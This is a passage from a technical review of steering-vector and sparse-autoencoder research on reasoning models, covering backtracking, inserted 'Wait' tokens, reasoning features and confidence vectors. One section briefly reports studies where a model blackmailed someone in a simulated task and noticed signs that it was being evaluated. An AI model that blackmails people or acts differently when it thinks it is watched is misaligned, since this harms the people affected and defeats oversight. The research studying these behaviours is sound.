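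So the vector barely changes the attention weights. Its effect through the values doesn't depend on those weights, because they always sum to 1 in each head. For example, a head that reads the values 4 and 6 with weights 0.7 and 0.3 outputs 4.6. Adding 2 to both values raises the output by 2, to 6.6, and would do the same with any other weights. The head therefore adds the same fixed vector in every context, and researchers could add that vector directly at Y instead. The group checked this by training a new vector at Y, which scored 38.8, slightly more than the original's 36.9.

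They conclude that the vector largely bypasses attention and works through the MLP and the unembedding matrix. The MLP's part may be smaller than this suggests. If the vector's direct effect through the unembedding matrix adds about as much as the last-layer vector does, it accounts for roughly 15 of the 22.6 points the second-to-last vector gains with sampling. With greedy decoding, the two vectors are less than a point apart. The MLP may therefore help largely by protecting against bad draws during sampling, though they didn't run the skip tests in a way that would show this.

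The vector also promotes more varied words at Y. It still promotes "To" at the start, but it also favours words about process over concluding words (in one example, "calculations" over "solution") and promotes newlines and the marks that open a Python comment. This looks like the case where a later layer turns a vector into higher scores for certain words. In Llama, adding the vector at Y kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

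A useful test would end the prompt with "To" both with and without this vector. If the vector still improved performance, that gain couldn't come from changing the first word.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to earlier layers

Most single-layer vectors did better than the last-layer one. To compare their effects, the group ran the Qwen model with and without each vector and averaged the differences in its final activations. The average shifts from all the other layers pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another but only about 0.21 to the last-layer vector's shift.

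The best fixed vector that training produced at the last layer scored 29.4, while the best vector from a middle layer scored 40.1. Unless training did poorly at the last layer, the extra 10.7 points (5.2 with greedy decoding) must depend on how the shift varies from one context to another. They can't come from a second, better set of favoured words that all the earlier vectors share, because training at the last layer should have produced that same fixed shift.

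A few layers after an early vector is added, the change it causes is nearly orthogonal to the vector the group trained at that depth, so the early vector doesn't simply turn into the later ones either.

Researchers usually add backtracking vectors at early or middle layers, such as layer 10 of 32 in the experiments by Ward and colleagues. The "To" result shows that a trained vector can work by promoting a word, and the experiment is a good model for testing other vectors, but it therefore isn't evidence that backtracking vectors work the same way.

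### Swapping words between two models

Researchers can also use this kind of replacement to study the overall effect of reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), either a base model or its reinforcement-learned version wrote the solution, and the other model supplied the next token at selected positions. Whichever model wrote the solution, accuracy changed smoothly with the number of swapped tokens. The gains from training were concentrated at a few positions where the two models disagreed strongly.

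The trained model picks each swapped token after reading the problem and everything written so far, so whatever it computes about the problem can influence the choice. A few well-placed tokens can convey the result of a lot of internal computation and decide the outcome. The token-swap result therefore doesn't show that training only changed some words. "To" is a stricter test because it is the same word for every problem, so the trained model doesn't need to choose it.

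### Appending "Wait" when the model tries to stop

The obvious word to substitute for a backtracking vector is "Wait", and researchers tried it before most of the work on steering reasoning models. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues published a method called budget forcing, which appended "Wait" when their model s1 was about to stop reasoning. The method raised the model's AIME 2024 score by about seven points, which is only two more correct answers because the competition has 30 problems.

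Their comparison of different words is more useful here. In each case except the first, they blocked the end of the reasoning twice.

| What they appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, model stops when it wants | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but model has to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
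| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

When the model was made to continue without an added word, it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA-Diamond. So the benefit of "Wait", where there is one, doesn't come from length alone. But the choice of word hardly matters. The model solved only one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", and its GPQA-Diamond score was the same with all three words. Any word that reopens the question seems to work about as well, which makes it hard to identify a vector with "Wait" in particular.

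Muennighoff and colleagues also report that accuracy levels off by the sixth "Wait" and that blocking the end of the model's reasoning too often can send it into loops. Later work found that long extensions lower accuracy. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that this happened sooner on easier problems.

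In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Guojun Wu let each model finish its solution, appended "Wait", and sent the whole conversation back to see what the model would write next. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B model gave the same answer as before 98.9% of the time, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 77.8% after one "Wait" and after two. In 55.6% of cases, its second new response was a word-for-word copy of the first. Some models opened with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated their solution, which Wu calls fake reflection. Others switched back and forth between answers. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered wrongly, corrected itself after the first "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the second.

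That distilled model belongs to the same family as those in most backtracking studies, so these numbers are a useful baseline. If steering made such a model change its answer on a tenth of problems, a "Wait" at the end wouldn't explain the change. A "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning still might, because the model has usually settled on an answer by the end of a solution.

### Putting text into the middle of a trace

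Inserting text at other points needs no access to activations, which makes it a baseline that any steering method ought to beat. Researchers in 2026 compared three ways of doing this while a model reasons:

- replace a tell-tale phrase with a prepared sentence whenever the phrase appears
- insert the same prepared sentence at random points, on average once every tenth of the trace
- delete the phrase and let the model write that part again until the phrase no longer appears, up to ten times

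They tried these methods in five safety-related settings, such as getting a model to stop blackmailing someone in a simulated task. Random insertion generally worked best, and replacing phrases was competitive in only one setting. Rewriting failed in all five because a model already heading towards a behaviour expressed it in different words.

That failure suggests that the behaviour didn't depend on the particular phrase, and that the earlier text or an internal state kept producing it without the phrase. The same could be true of "Wait", in which case a vector that only made the word rarer would leave most of the backtracking in place.

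The success of random insertion is harder to apply to steering because the prepared sentences stated a conclusion outright. In one setting, the model had noticed signs that it was being evaluated, and the researchers replaced "Wait, but" with a sentence saying that this was clearly a real deployment. We wouldn't expect a single "Wait" to have that much influence. The comparison also included no steering vectors, so we don't know how one would have done on the same tasks. Inserted text doesn't always determine the final answer either. In some runs, the model went along with a harmful request in its reasoning but still refused it in its final answer.

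For a backtracking vector, a fair version of this experiment would count the extra occurrences of "Wait" that appear under steering and insert the same number at random sentence breaks in an unsteered run. If the model then changed its answer as often as it does under steering, there would be little need for an internal explanation.

### Equal scores by different routes

A typed word can produce the same behaviour as a vector without working in the same way. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt will put a model into exactly the internal state that steering produces. But prompts can reach only scattered points in the space of activations, and a steered state could miss all of them and still be very close to one. Two different states can also lead to the same behaviour through the same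 mechanism, so the theorem doesn't show that prompting and steering work differently.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treated a prompt instruction as a kind of steering and compared its effect on the activations with that of common steering methods. The common methods didn't match the instruction's effect. A simple vector came closer when its strength varied from token to token, and it also steered better. Text seems to act strongly at some positions and weakly at others, while an ordinary steering vector acts equally at all of them.

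The typed word may also change the internal state that researchers want to rule out as a cause. When a model reads "Wait", its layers may raise whatever quantity tracks doubt. If a vector raises that quantity directly and a typed "Wait" raises it indirectly, both could lead to the same number of corrections, and the word would appear to explain the vector's effect completely. The last-layer vector doesn't have this problem because it can act only through words. For a middle-layer vector, researchers would also need to add the vector while blocking "Wait" and its synonyms, and check whether the benefit remains.

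### When the word doesn't work

A failed replacement is even weaker evidence, because the researchers may have tried the wrong word. In Llama, the logit lens ranked "final" just above "Step". If the researchers had typed "final" and seen no gain, they might have concluded that the last-layer vector does more than promote words, which can't be true at that layer. A vector can also make fifty words slightly more likely, in which case no single word will reproduce its effect.

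Where a word is inserted matters as much as which word it is. A "Wait" added at the end of the reasoning will mostly act like the recall waits that Hwang and colleagues describe, which lead to phrases like "let me double-check", regardless of what a vector does earlier in the reasoning. In its tests of appended words, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) takes the end to be the marker that closes the reasoning in some models and the line that begins "Answer:" in others.

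Researchers could give the word its best chance of reproducing the vector's effect by inserting it where the steered model writes it. They would find the first point where the steered model writes a "Wait" that the unsteered model doesn't, take the text up to there, remove the vector, and insert the word. One insertion at a time is best, since the two traces diverge after it. But the choice of place may contain information, as it does when a trained model picks which tokens to swap. If "Wait" helps at the points chosen under steering but not at random ones, the word explains what happens after each point, but researchers still have to explain why the steered model wrote it there.

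## Tests of reasoning features with inserted words and paraphrases

Inserting "Wait" into a trace shows how the word affects the model's output. Researchers can also insert such words into unrelated text to check whether the words alone activate an internal direction. They have mostly tested directions from sparse autoencoders, which are an alternative to the difference of means for finding steering vectors.

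A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components, called features:

f = σ(E·h + c)

ĥ = D·f + e

Here h is the activation, f is a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. σ sets negative values to zero, and c and e are constants. Each feature has a row in E, which determines when the feature is active, and a column in D, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation. To steer with a feature, researchers add its column of D to the residual stream. Training needs no contrast set, but someone still has to decide which of the thousands of features relate to reasoning.

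### Choosing features by the words around them

An early attempt, first posted in March 2025, comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B. To find reasoning features, they chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its traces than people do in written solutions to the same problems. Each feature then got a score:

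score = (its share of all activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (its share elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. H ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when a feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a low score. Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring features, read examples of the text that activated them, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

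Galichin and colleagues steered with each of the 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then ran further tests on those nine and on one feature that shortened traces. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 16 of 30 problems (53.3%) to 20 (66.7%). This is the best result from ten features on a small test, so the true gain is probably smaller. They don't report steering with unrelated features, which might have raised accuracy as much.

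They interpreted the feature behind that gain as representing uncertainty. It made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, whereas a vector that only inserted more "Wait"s would normally make traces longer.

They also looked for the 46 features in the base model. An autoencoder trained on the base model with ordinary text contained none of them. Further training on reasoning traces, still with the base model, produced 4% of them. Most appeared (51% or 60%, depending on the order of training) only when they used both the reasoning model and its traces. A feature that just registers the word "wait" as the model reads it should also have appeared in the base model, which read the same traces. The features therefore seem to depend on something the model learned in distillation, though that could be the habit of predicting "Wait".

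The apparent conflict with Ward and colleagues, who got a working backtracking vector from the base model, may come from how Galichin and colleagues matched features. They counted a feature as present only if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other autoencoder was at least 0.7. The two vectors from Ward and colleagues had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they would only just have counted as a match.

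### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
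- **Semantic invariance.** Its activity stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words without changing the logic.

They chose candidates by the first criterion, using 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text from a large web corpus. The reasoning came either from traces on hard mathematics problems or from a dataset of general questions. For each passage they took a feature's highest value at any token, and then computed Cohen's d:

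d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / (pooled standard deviation)

A feature that averages 14 on reasoning and 10 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 5, has a Cohen's d of 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. The 100 features with the highest scores were kept for each combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method.

Two choices by Ma and colleagues limit what their results can show about backtracking. They cut every passage to 64 tokens, which mostly leaves the opening of a trace, where the model restates the problem and makes a plan. Backtracking usually comes later. Also, only one of their six models, DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, is a reasoning model, and the others processed traces that different models had written. For the distilled model, they reused the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues but picked the features themselves, so they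 didn't test the 46 features directly.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting short phrases. They then recomputed d between 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without, and classified each feature by the method with the strongest effect.

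| Label | d after insertion | Distilled Llama, mathematics | Distilled Llama, general questions | Range over 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 46% | 25% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 14% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19% | 20% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 23% | 41% | 10–55% |

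The paper reports that inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates, a range that comes from adding the first three rows together. This range holds for the 14 main configurations, although the abstract applies it to all 22. Across all 22, the share ranges from 43%, in two runs with Google's older Gemma-2 models, to 96%, in a run that ranked features by a different measure. In the Gemma-2 models, at most 8% of the candidates were token-driven in the strict sense.

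Counting the weak effects makes the headline result look stronger than it is. At d = 0.2, the inserted words move the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so this shift is unlikely to be due to chance. But a feature that responds slightly to a word can still respond mostly to something else.

For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, the effect of insertion on absolute activation values looks much larger in the mean than in the median. Insertion raised the mean from 417 to 550, closing 94% of the gap to reasoning text (558). It raised the median from 26 to 69, closing only 36% of the gap to reasoning text (144). A few features with very large values probably dominate the means.

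A strong response to an inserted word doesn't show that a feature represents only the word. "Wait" in the middle of a passage is evidence that the writer has noticed a problem, so a feature that tracks doubt should become more active when the model reads it. One way to distinguish a doubt feature from a token feature would be to insert the same word with another meaning, as in "wait for the bus". A feature that is just as active there is probably responding to the token.

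### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features, which inserted words had barely moved, went through a harder test. Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a feature's favourite tokens and some passages on which it was most active, and asked for a guess at what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text:

1. Passages without reasoning that fit the guess. One counted as a counterexample if it brought the feature above half of its highest value on reasoning text.
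2. Paraphrases of the most activating reasoning passages. One counted if the feature fell below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop early after three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 features per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine.

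Some of the printed examples show convincingly that a feature detects a phrase rather than reasoning. One feature in Gemma-3-4B is active on the "I" in "First, I need to", and it is just as active when the sentence goes on to describe wiping a table as when it introduces a calculation.

Other examples are weaker because the text labelled as non-reasoning contains reasoning. In one, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. Most people would call that reasoning, at least of a practical kind, and a feature for working out what to do next should be active there.

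The paraphrases also sometimes change more than the wording. In one original passage, the writer decides that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction. The paraphrase states that the problem needs arithmetic and describes the calculation, but leaves out the act of deciding. If the feature represents choosing the next step, it was correctly inactive on the paraphrase.

This is also a search for failures, not a measurement of how a feature behaves on typical paraphrases. The original passages were those with the highest activation, so almost any rewriting would lower it somewhat. It would help to know how many untouched reasoning passages fall below the 5% line. Still, the drops are very large, and Gemini's searches were usually short. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three quarters took one or two, so in each of those cases at least three of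 at most ten paraphrases worked.

### Why an autoencoder might prefer a word

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why autoencoder features represent words rather than reasoning. Training penalizes the autoencoder for every active feature. If reasoning passages share a word such as "wait", one feature can represent it with little penalty. If the rest of what makes them reasoning varies in many ways from passage to passage, representing it would take many features with small values, each too small to justify its penalty, so the autoencoder keeps the word and drops the rest.

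In symbols, the activation on a reasoning passage is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of the word, a is its size, and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with total size b. All k directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder picks the feature values z that minimise

‖h − W·z‖² + λ·(|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

W has the k directions as its columns, and λ is the price of activity. The solution moves each component of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it is smaller than that. The word keeps a value of a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. For the other features, the theorem gives a limit:

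expected value of (z₂² + … + z_k²) ≤ b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ·√(k − 1)/(2b)

If λ/b stays the same, this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The word keeps 0.8 of its size however many other directions there are. Of the squared size of the random part, the autoencoder keeps about 50% when it is spread over 4 directions, 15% over 25 and 1% over 100. (These are exact values, from a formula in the proof.)

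The theorem assumes a very simple model in which the word has a single fixed direction, everything else about reasoning is random noise with no preferred direction, and the autoencoder already has exactly the right directions. It covers how the autoencoder encodes an activation, not how the autoencoder learns its features. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which seems fair.

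For backtracking, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the reasoning part is spread across many directions. If a model stores doubt about its current approach along one direction, an autoencoder can represent that direction as easily as "wait", and v₁ could just as well stand for doubt. The theorem explains how an autoencoder could miss a process that looks different every time, but it gives no reason to expect one to miss a simple upstream state.

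### What the small steering study adds

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three features for mathematics, at twice each feature's highest value on reasoning text.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score well below that suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Steering the same features at a lower strength might have been more informative. The study measured only accuracy, so its results don't establish whether steering affected how often the model checked its work or changed course. Ma and colleagues themselves don't treat accuracy under steering as reliable evidence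 about what a feature represents.

### Features chosen by their effect on "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues took features from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents the activations of the base model and the reasoning model together. They ranked these features by their estimated effect on the probability of "wait" just before the model writes it. Ma and colleagues instead selected features by the text on which they are active. A feature that is active before "wait" can't be responding to that "wait", but it could be responding to an earlier one or to another phrase.

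Most of their evidence for distinct reasoning patterns comes from steering on one prompt, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, recalled unrelated facts, said it didn't know, or concluded its answer. Several of these patterns came from features that lower the probability of "wait", so boosting that word probably doesn't explain them, though boosting some other phrase might. In the uncertainty example, the steered model repeatedly writes "I don't know", which could happen if the feature simply made those words more likely.

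Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering for the first 100 tokens. With the three features that make "wait" less likely, accuracy was between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering, and the median trace grew by 21% to 39%. With the one that makes "wait" more likely, accuracy fell to 61% and the median trace grew by 45%. A judge model rated how well the steered text matched each feature's intended pattern, and the scores were 83, 58, 36 and 31 on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers think the judge was too strict. Even so, only one of the four patterns was unmistakable when they tested more than a single prompt.

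They ran neither an insertion test nor a paraphrase test. The features that produce "WaitWait..." would probably fail both. For the other features, a good paraphrase test would take a trace that has reached a dead end, rewrite the last few sentences without changing the mathematics, and check whether the feature is still active. This would test semantic invariance at the point where the model decides whether to backtrack, which a test using only the first 64 tokens of a trace can't do.

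### Directions found without labels

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present RISE, a method that does not start from a list of reasoning words, in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025). They split traces by DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B into steps, recorded the activation at the break that ends each step, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations. Other papers also work with whole steps or sentences. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) rebuilds the text of a step from a sparse code and the preceding steps, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features.

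Zhang and colleagues use labels later, to identify which features stand for reflection. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and they averaged the features that were strongly active on reflection but not on backtracking. GPT-5's labels agreed with a keyword rule on more than 85% of steps. This may mean that the labels are reliable, or that GPT-5 also relies largely on words such as "Wait". The figure includes steps that both methods labelled "other", so agreement on the reflective steps alone could be lower.

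Steering had a strong effect on reflection. The unsteered model wrote 90.5 reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems. Removing one and a half times the component along the reflection vector cut this to 58.6, and adding the same amount raised it to 166.9. The vector came from mathematics but also worked on science questions and logic puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, adding the component raised reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and removing it lowered them to 45.4.

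However, Zhang and colleagues took this vector from the final layer and applied it only at the last token of each step. Like the last-layer vector that promoted "To", it can therefore act only through the next word, which here is the first word of the next step. The result is a clear example of a token-level effect, in which changing the opening words of steps is enough to nearly double reflection or remove a third of it.

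Their confidence vector works in the same way. They searched for a combination of features that makes the next-token probabilities as concentrated as possible, again at the final layer. "Confidence" here refers to this concentration, which isn't the same as being sure of an answer. Steering with the vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell by one problem out of 30. "Wait" became less common as the first word of a step, and numbers became more common.

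Zhang and colleagues report no insertion or paraphrase tests either, but those tests could not have changed the conclusion about how steering works at the final layer. A final-layer feature might pass both tests because it carries information, computed in earlier layers, that the last reasoning step needs checking. Steering with that feature would still act only by changing the next word.

### What activates a feature and what steering with it does

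In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's row in the encoder E determines when it is active, while researchers steer by adding its column in the decoder D. The row and column are often similar in practice, but they don't have to match. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks the word "Wait" and the second tracks doubt. A feature with the row (1, 0) and the column (0.6, 0.8) becomes active whenever the word appears, so it fails the insertion test. Yet steering with it adds 0.8 to the number for doubt and only 0.6 to the number for the word.

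The strict definition would also exclude features that are part of how backtracking works. After writing "Wait", a model usually reconsiders something, so some component must detect the word and pass that information on. A feature that does this responds to a token and stops activating when the word is paraphrased. But if researchers removed it, the model might write "Wait" and continue without reconsidering anything. Steering with it could also start a recheck without the word, since later layers would receive the signal that normally follows a written "Wait". Such a feature is a confound for the claim that it represents reasoning, but it still has a role in producing reasoning.

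Testing whether a feature has a causal role requires changing it and observing the result. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied feature values from a run in which a model reasoned step by step into a run without such reasoning, which made the answer more probable. This shows that the features carry something useful, whatever words activate them, but not whether they represent a phrase, an intermediate result or a state such as doubt.

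Ma and colleagues show that a large difference in activity between reasoning and ordinary text is poor evidence that a single feature represents reasoning, because nearly every feature they picked this way also responds to wording. This finding is narrower than their title might suggest. They say that a feature could mix a word with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features.

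The insertion test would also work on a difference-of-means vector. Researchers would measure how far activations move along the vector when "Wait" is inserted into ordinary text, and again in unsteered traces just before the model corrects itself without a marker word. If the activations move only in the first case, the vector mostly represents the word, but if they move in both, it represents something the word and the silent correction share.

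## Tests of whether a vector for one behaviour controls another

If a vector works only by promoting certain words, it should have little effect on a behaviour that uses different words. Researchers can therefore build a vector from one output and test it on another. Suppose a model states its confidence as a digit, and a vector built from those digits also changes how often the model writes "Wait". Promoting 9 over 6 would explain the effect on the digits but not on "Wait", so later layers must be responding to something both outputs depend on.

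Testing a vector on the same task it came from gives much weaker evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions on which it could answer 1 to 4 or abstain with 5. They derived a vector by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close. Steering with this vector moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. But a vector that raised the scores of the digits 1 to 4 and lowered the score of 5 would do the same. In a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, but they computed that confidence from the probabilities of the same five digits.

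### Models that propose the same answer many times

Cheng and colleagues ran the cross-behaviour test on backtracking. They studied answer proposals, which are sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 5" but not "Maybe the answer is 5". A judge model identified the proposals in traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen 3 and one of DeepSeek's distilled models. About 89% of its picks matched the researchers' own labels. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

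In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer. On average, Olmo proposed that answer 8.6 times, Qwen 6.0 times and the distilled model 4.7 times. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise finds that most reflections confirm an existing answer, and that models reflect more on easier problems. The second finding counts against the idea that doubt drives backtracking, since we would expect more doubt on harder problems. However, a model may do most of its backtracking on a hard problem before it first proposes an answer.

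### A vector made from stated confidence

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read off the probabilities of the ten digits:

stated confidence = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

A model that gives 8 and 9 an equal chance has a stated confidence of 8.5. The vector is the average activation at the final "is" for 100 proposals above the median, minus the average for 100 below it.

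Both halves of this contrast set end in the same words and are followed by a digit, so there is no obvious reason for the vector to contain "Wait". The vector also depends little on how the question was asked. Scales of 1 to 100 and of "low", "medium" and "high" gave almost identical rankings of the proposals. Within each model, vectors from different benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

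For comparison, they used the commitment vector described earlier, which contrasts the last proposal in a trace with the ones before it. They added each vector at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token was a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". They also added each vector at the end of the confidence question and recorded the digit the model gave.

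The table shows the difference between the effect of adding a vector and the effect of subtracting it. Backtracking is measured in percentage points and stated confidence in points on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Vector built from | Backtracking, Olmo | Backtracking, Qwen | Backtracking, distilled | Confidence, Olmo | Confidence, Qwen | Confidence, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 58.5 | 64.5 | 74.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
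| Stated confidence, matched for position | 50.6 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Last proposal against earlier ones | 55.6 | 64.1 | 81.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a backtracking word | 78.6 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

In Olmo, for example, subtracting the confidence vector raised the chance of a backtracking word by 36.1 points and adding it lowered the chance by 22.4 points, a difference of 58.5 points between the two interventions. The confidence vector steered backtracking about as well as the commitment vector, even though the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03.

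These are the best results from five vectors of each kind, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect. Olmo's confidence vector from GPQA-Diamond moved backtracking by only 23.7 points. Cheng and colleagues also don't report steering with random vectors, which would have been a useful check for general disturbance because at full strength the added vector is as long as an average activation. But a general disturbance should move backtracking in the same direction whether they add or subtract the vector, and here adding and subtracting had opposite effects.

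The best layers for the two vectors also differ. The confidence vector affected backtracking most in the middle layers and lost much of its effect near the output, while the commitment vector stayed effective up to the last layers. A vector that directly raised the score of "Wait" should still work near the output. The confidence vector therefore seems to depend on processing in later layers, like the backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues took from a base model.

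### Why the transfer might work in only one direction

The commitment vector barely changed stated confidence. Subtracting it had 6% to 19% of the effect of subtracting the confidence vector. Adding it had 31% to 59% of the confidence vector's effect, but this comparison is misleading because many proposals already scored close to 9 and had little room to rise. Among proposals that started with low confidence, the confidence vector changed stated confidence much more than the commitment vector did in both directions.

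A small example shows how such a one-way result could arise. Suppose an activation contains one number for confidence and another for the score of "Wait", and a later layer subtracts the first from the second. The stated digit depends only on confidence. Adding (1, 0) raises the digit and lowers the score of "Wait" by 1. Adding (0, −1) lowers the score by the same amount but doesn't change the digit, because the score doesn't affect confidence. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, close to that of the real ones.

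The failure could also come from where the researchers added the vector. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models work out their confidence right after answering and retrieve it later, when the prompt asks for it. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the end of the question worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the line break had no effect.

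If the models that Cheng and colleagues studied work the same way, a vector added at the end of the question may be too late to affect how they compute their confidence. A fairer test of the reverse transfer would add the commitment vector at the proposal, before asking about confidence.

### Next-word probability and position

Stated confidence might just reflect how likely the model was to backtrack. To check this, Cheng and colleagues built a vector from proposals where a backtracking word had a probability above 50% and proposals where its probability was lower. As the table shows, this vector steered backtracking more strongly than any other but moved stated confidence by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. We would expect a larger effect on confidence if it reflected the next word's probability. This result may also depend on where the vector was added.

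Stated confidence also tends to rise during a trace. High-confidence proposals came 0.27 later on average than low-confidence ones, on a scale from 0 for the first proposal to 1 for the last, so the vector could have represented how far the model was through the trace. Cheng and colleagues sorted the proposals into four groups (first, early, late and last) and drew equal numbers of high- and low-confidence proposals from each. This removed 83% of the difference in position, and a vector computed from this sample kept 89% of the original vector's effect on backtracking.

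Because the last proposals formed a separate group, the two halves also contained equal numbers of proposals after which the model stopped. The matched vector therefore can't be a commitment vector. In Qwen, though, matching reduced the effect on stated confidence from 4.3 points to 2.7, so position had contributed part of the original effect.

The logit lens readings mentioned earlier are consistent with this, since they show words about certainty for the confidence vector and connectives for the commitment vector. In Olmo, the token that the commitment vector promotes most in the stopping direction is the start of the marker that closes the reasoning. The readings for the other two models are noisier but contain similar words in Chinese. None of the ten words that Olmo's confidence vector promotes most in the doubtful direction is a usual backtracking word, although this reading leaves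 out the later layers.

### Steering compared with confident and hedging sentences

A model could also become more likely to stop because it has just written a confident sentence. Cheng and colleagues took proposals that were followed by a backtracking word and either replaced each one with a confident version or added a confident sentence after it. As a control, they used the neutral sentence "So the answer is" with the answer filled in. They compared these changes with adding the confidence vector at a single token.

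| Intervention | Model | Change in chance of a backtracking word | Change in share of traces ending within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence added | Olmo | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Neutral sentence added | Qwen | −3.4 | +18.2 |
| Neutral sentence added | Distilled | −10.8 | +23.8 |
| Confident sentence added | Olmo | −2.7 | +15.9 |
| Confident sentence added | Qwen | −13.9 | +27.3 |
| Confident sentence added | Distilled | −31.0 | +44.2 |
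| Vector added at full strength | Olmo | −47.9 | +10.5 |
| Vector added at full strength | Qwen | −70.3 | +15.6 |
| Vector added at full strength | Distilled | −70.8 | +26.2 |

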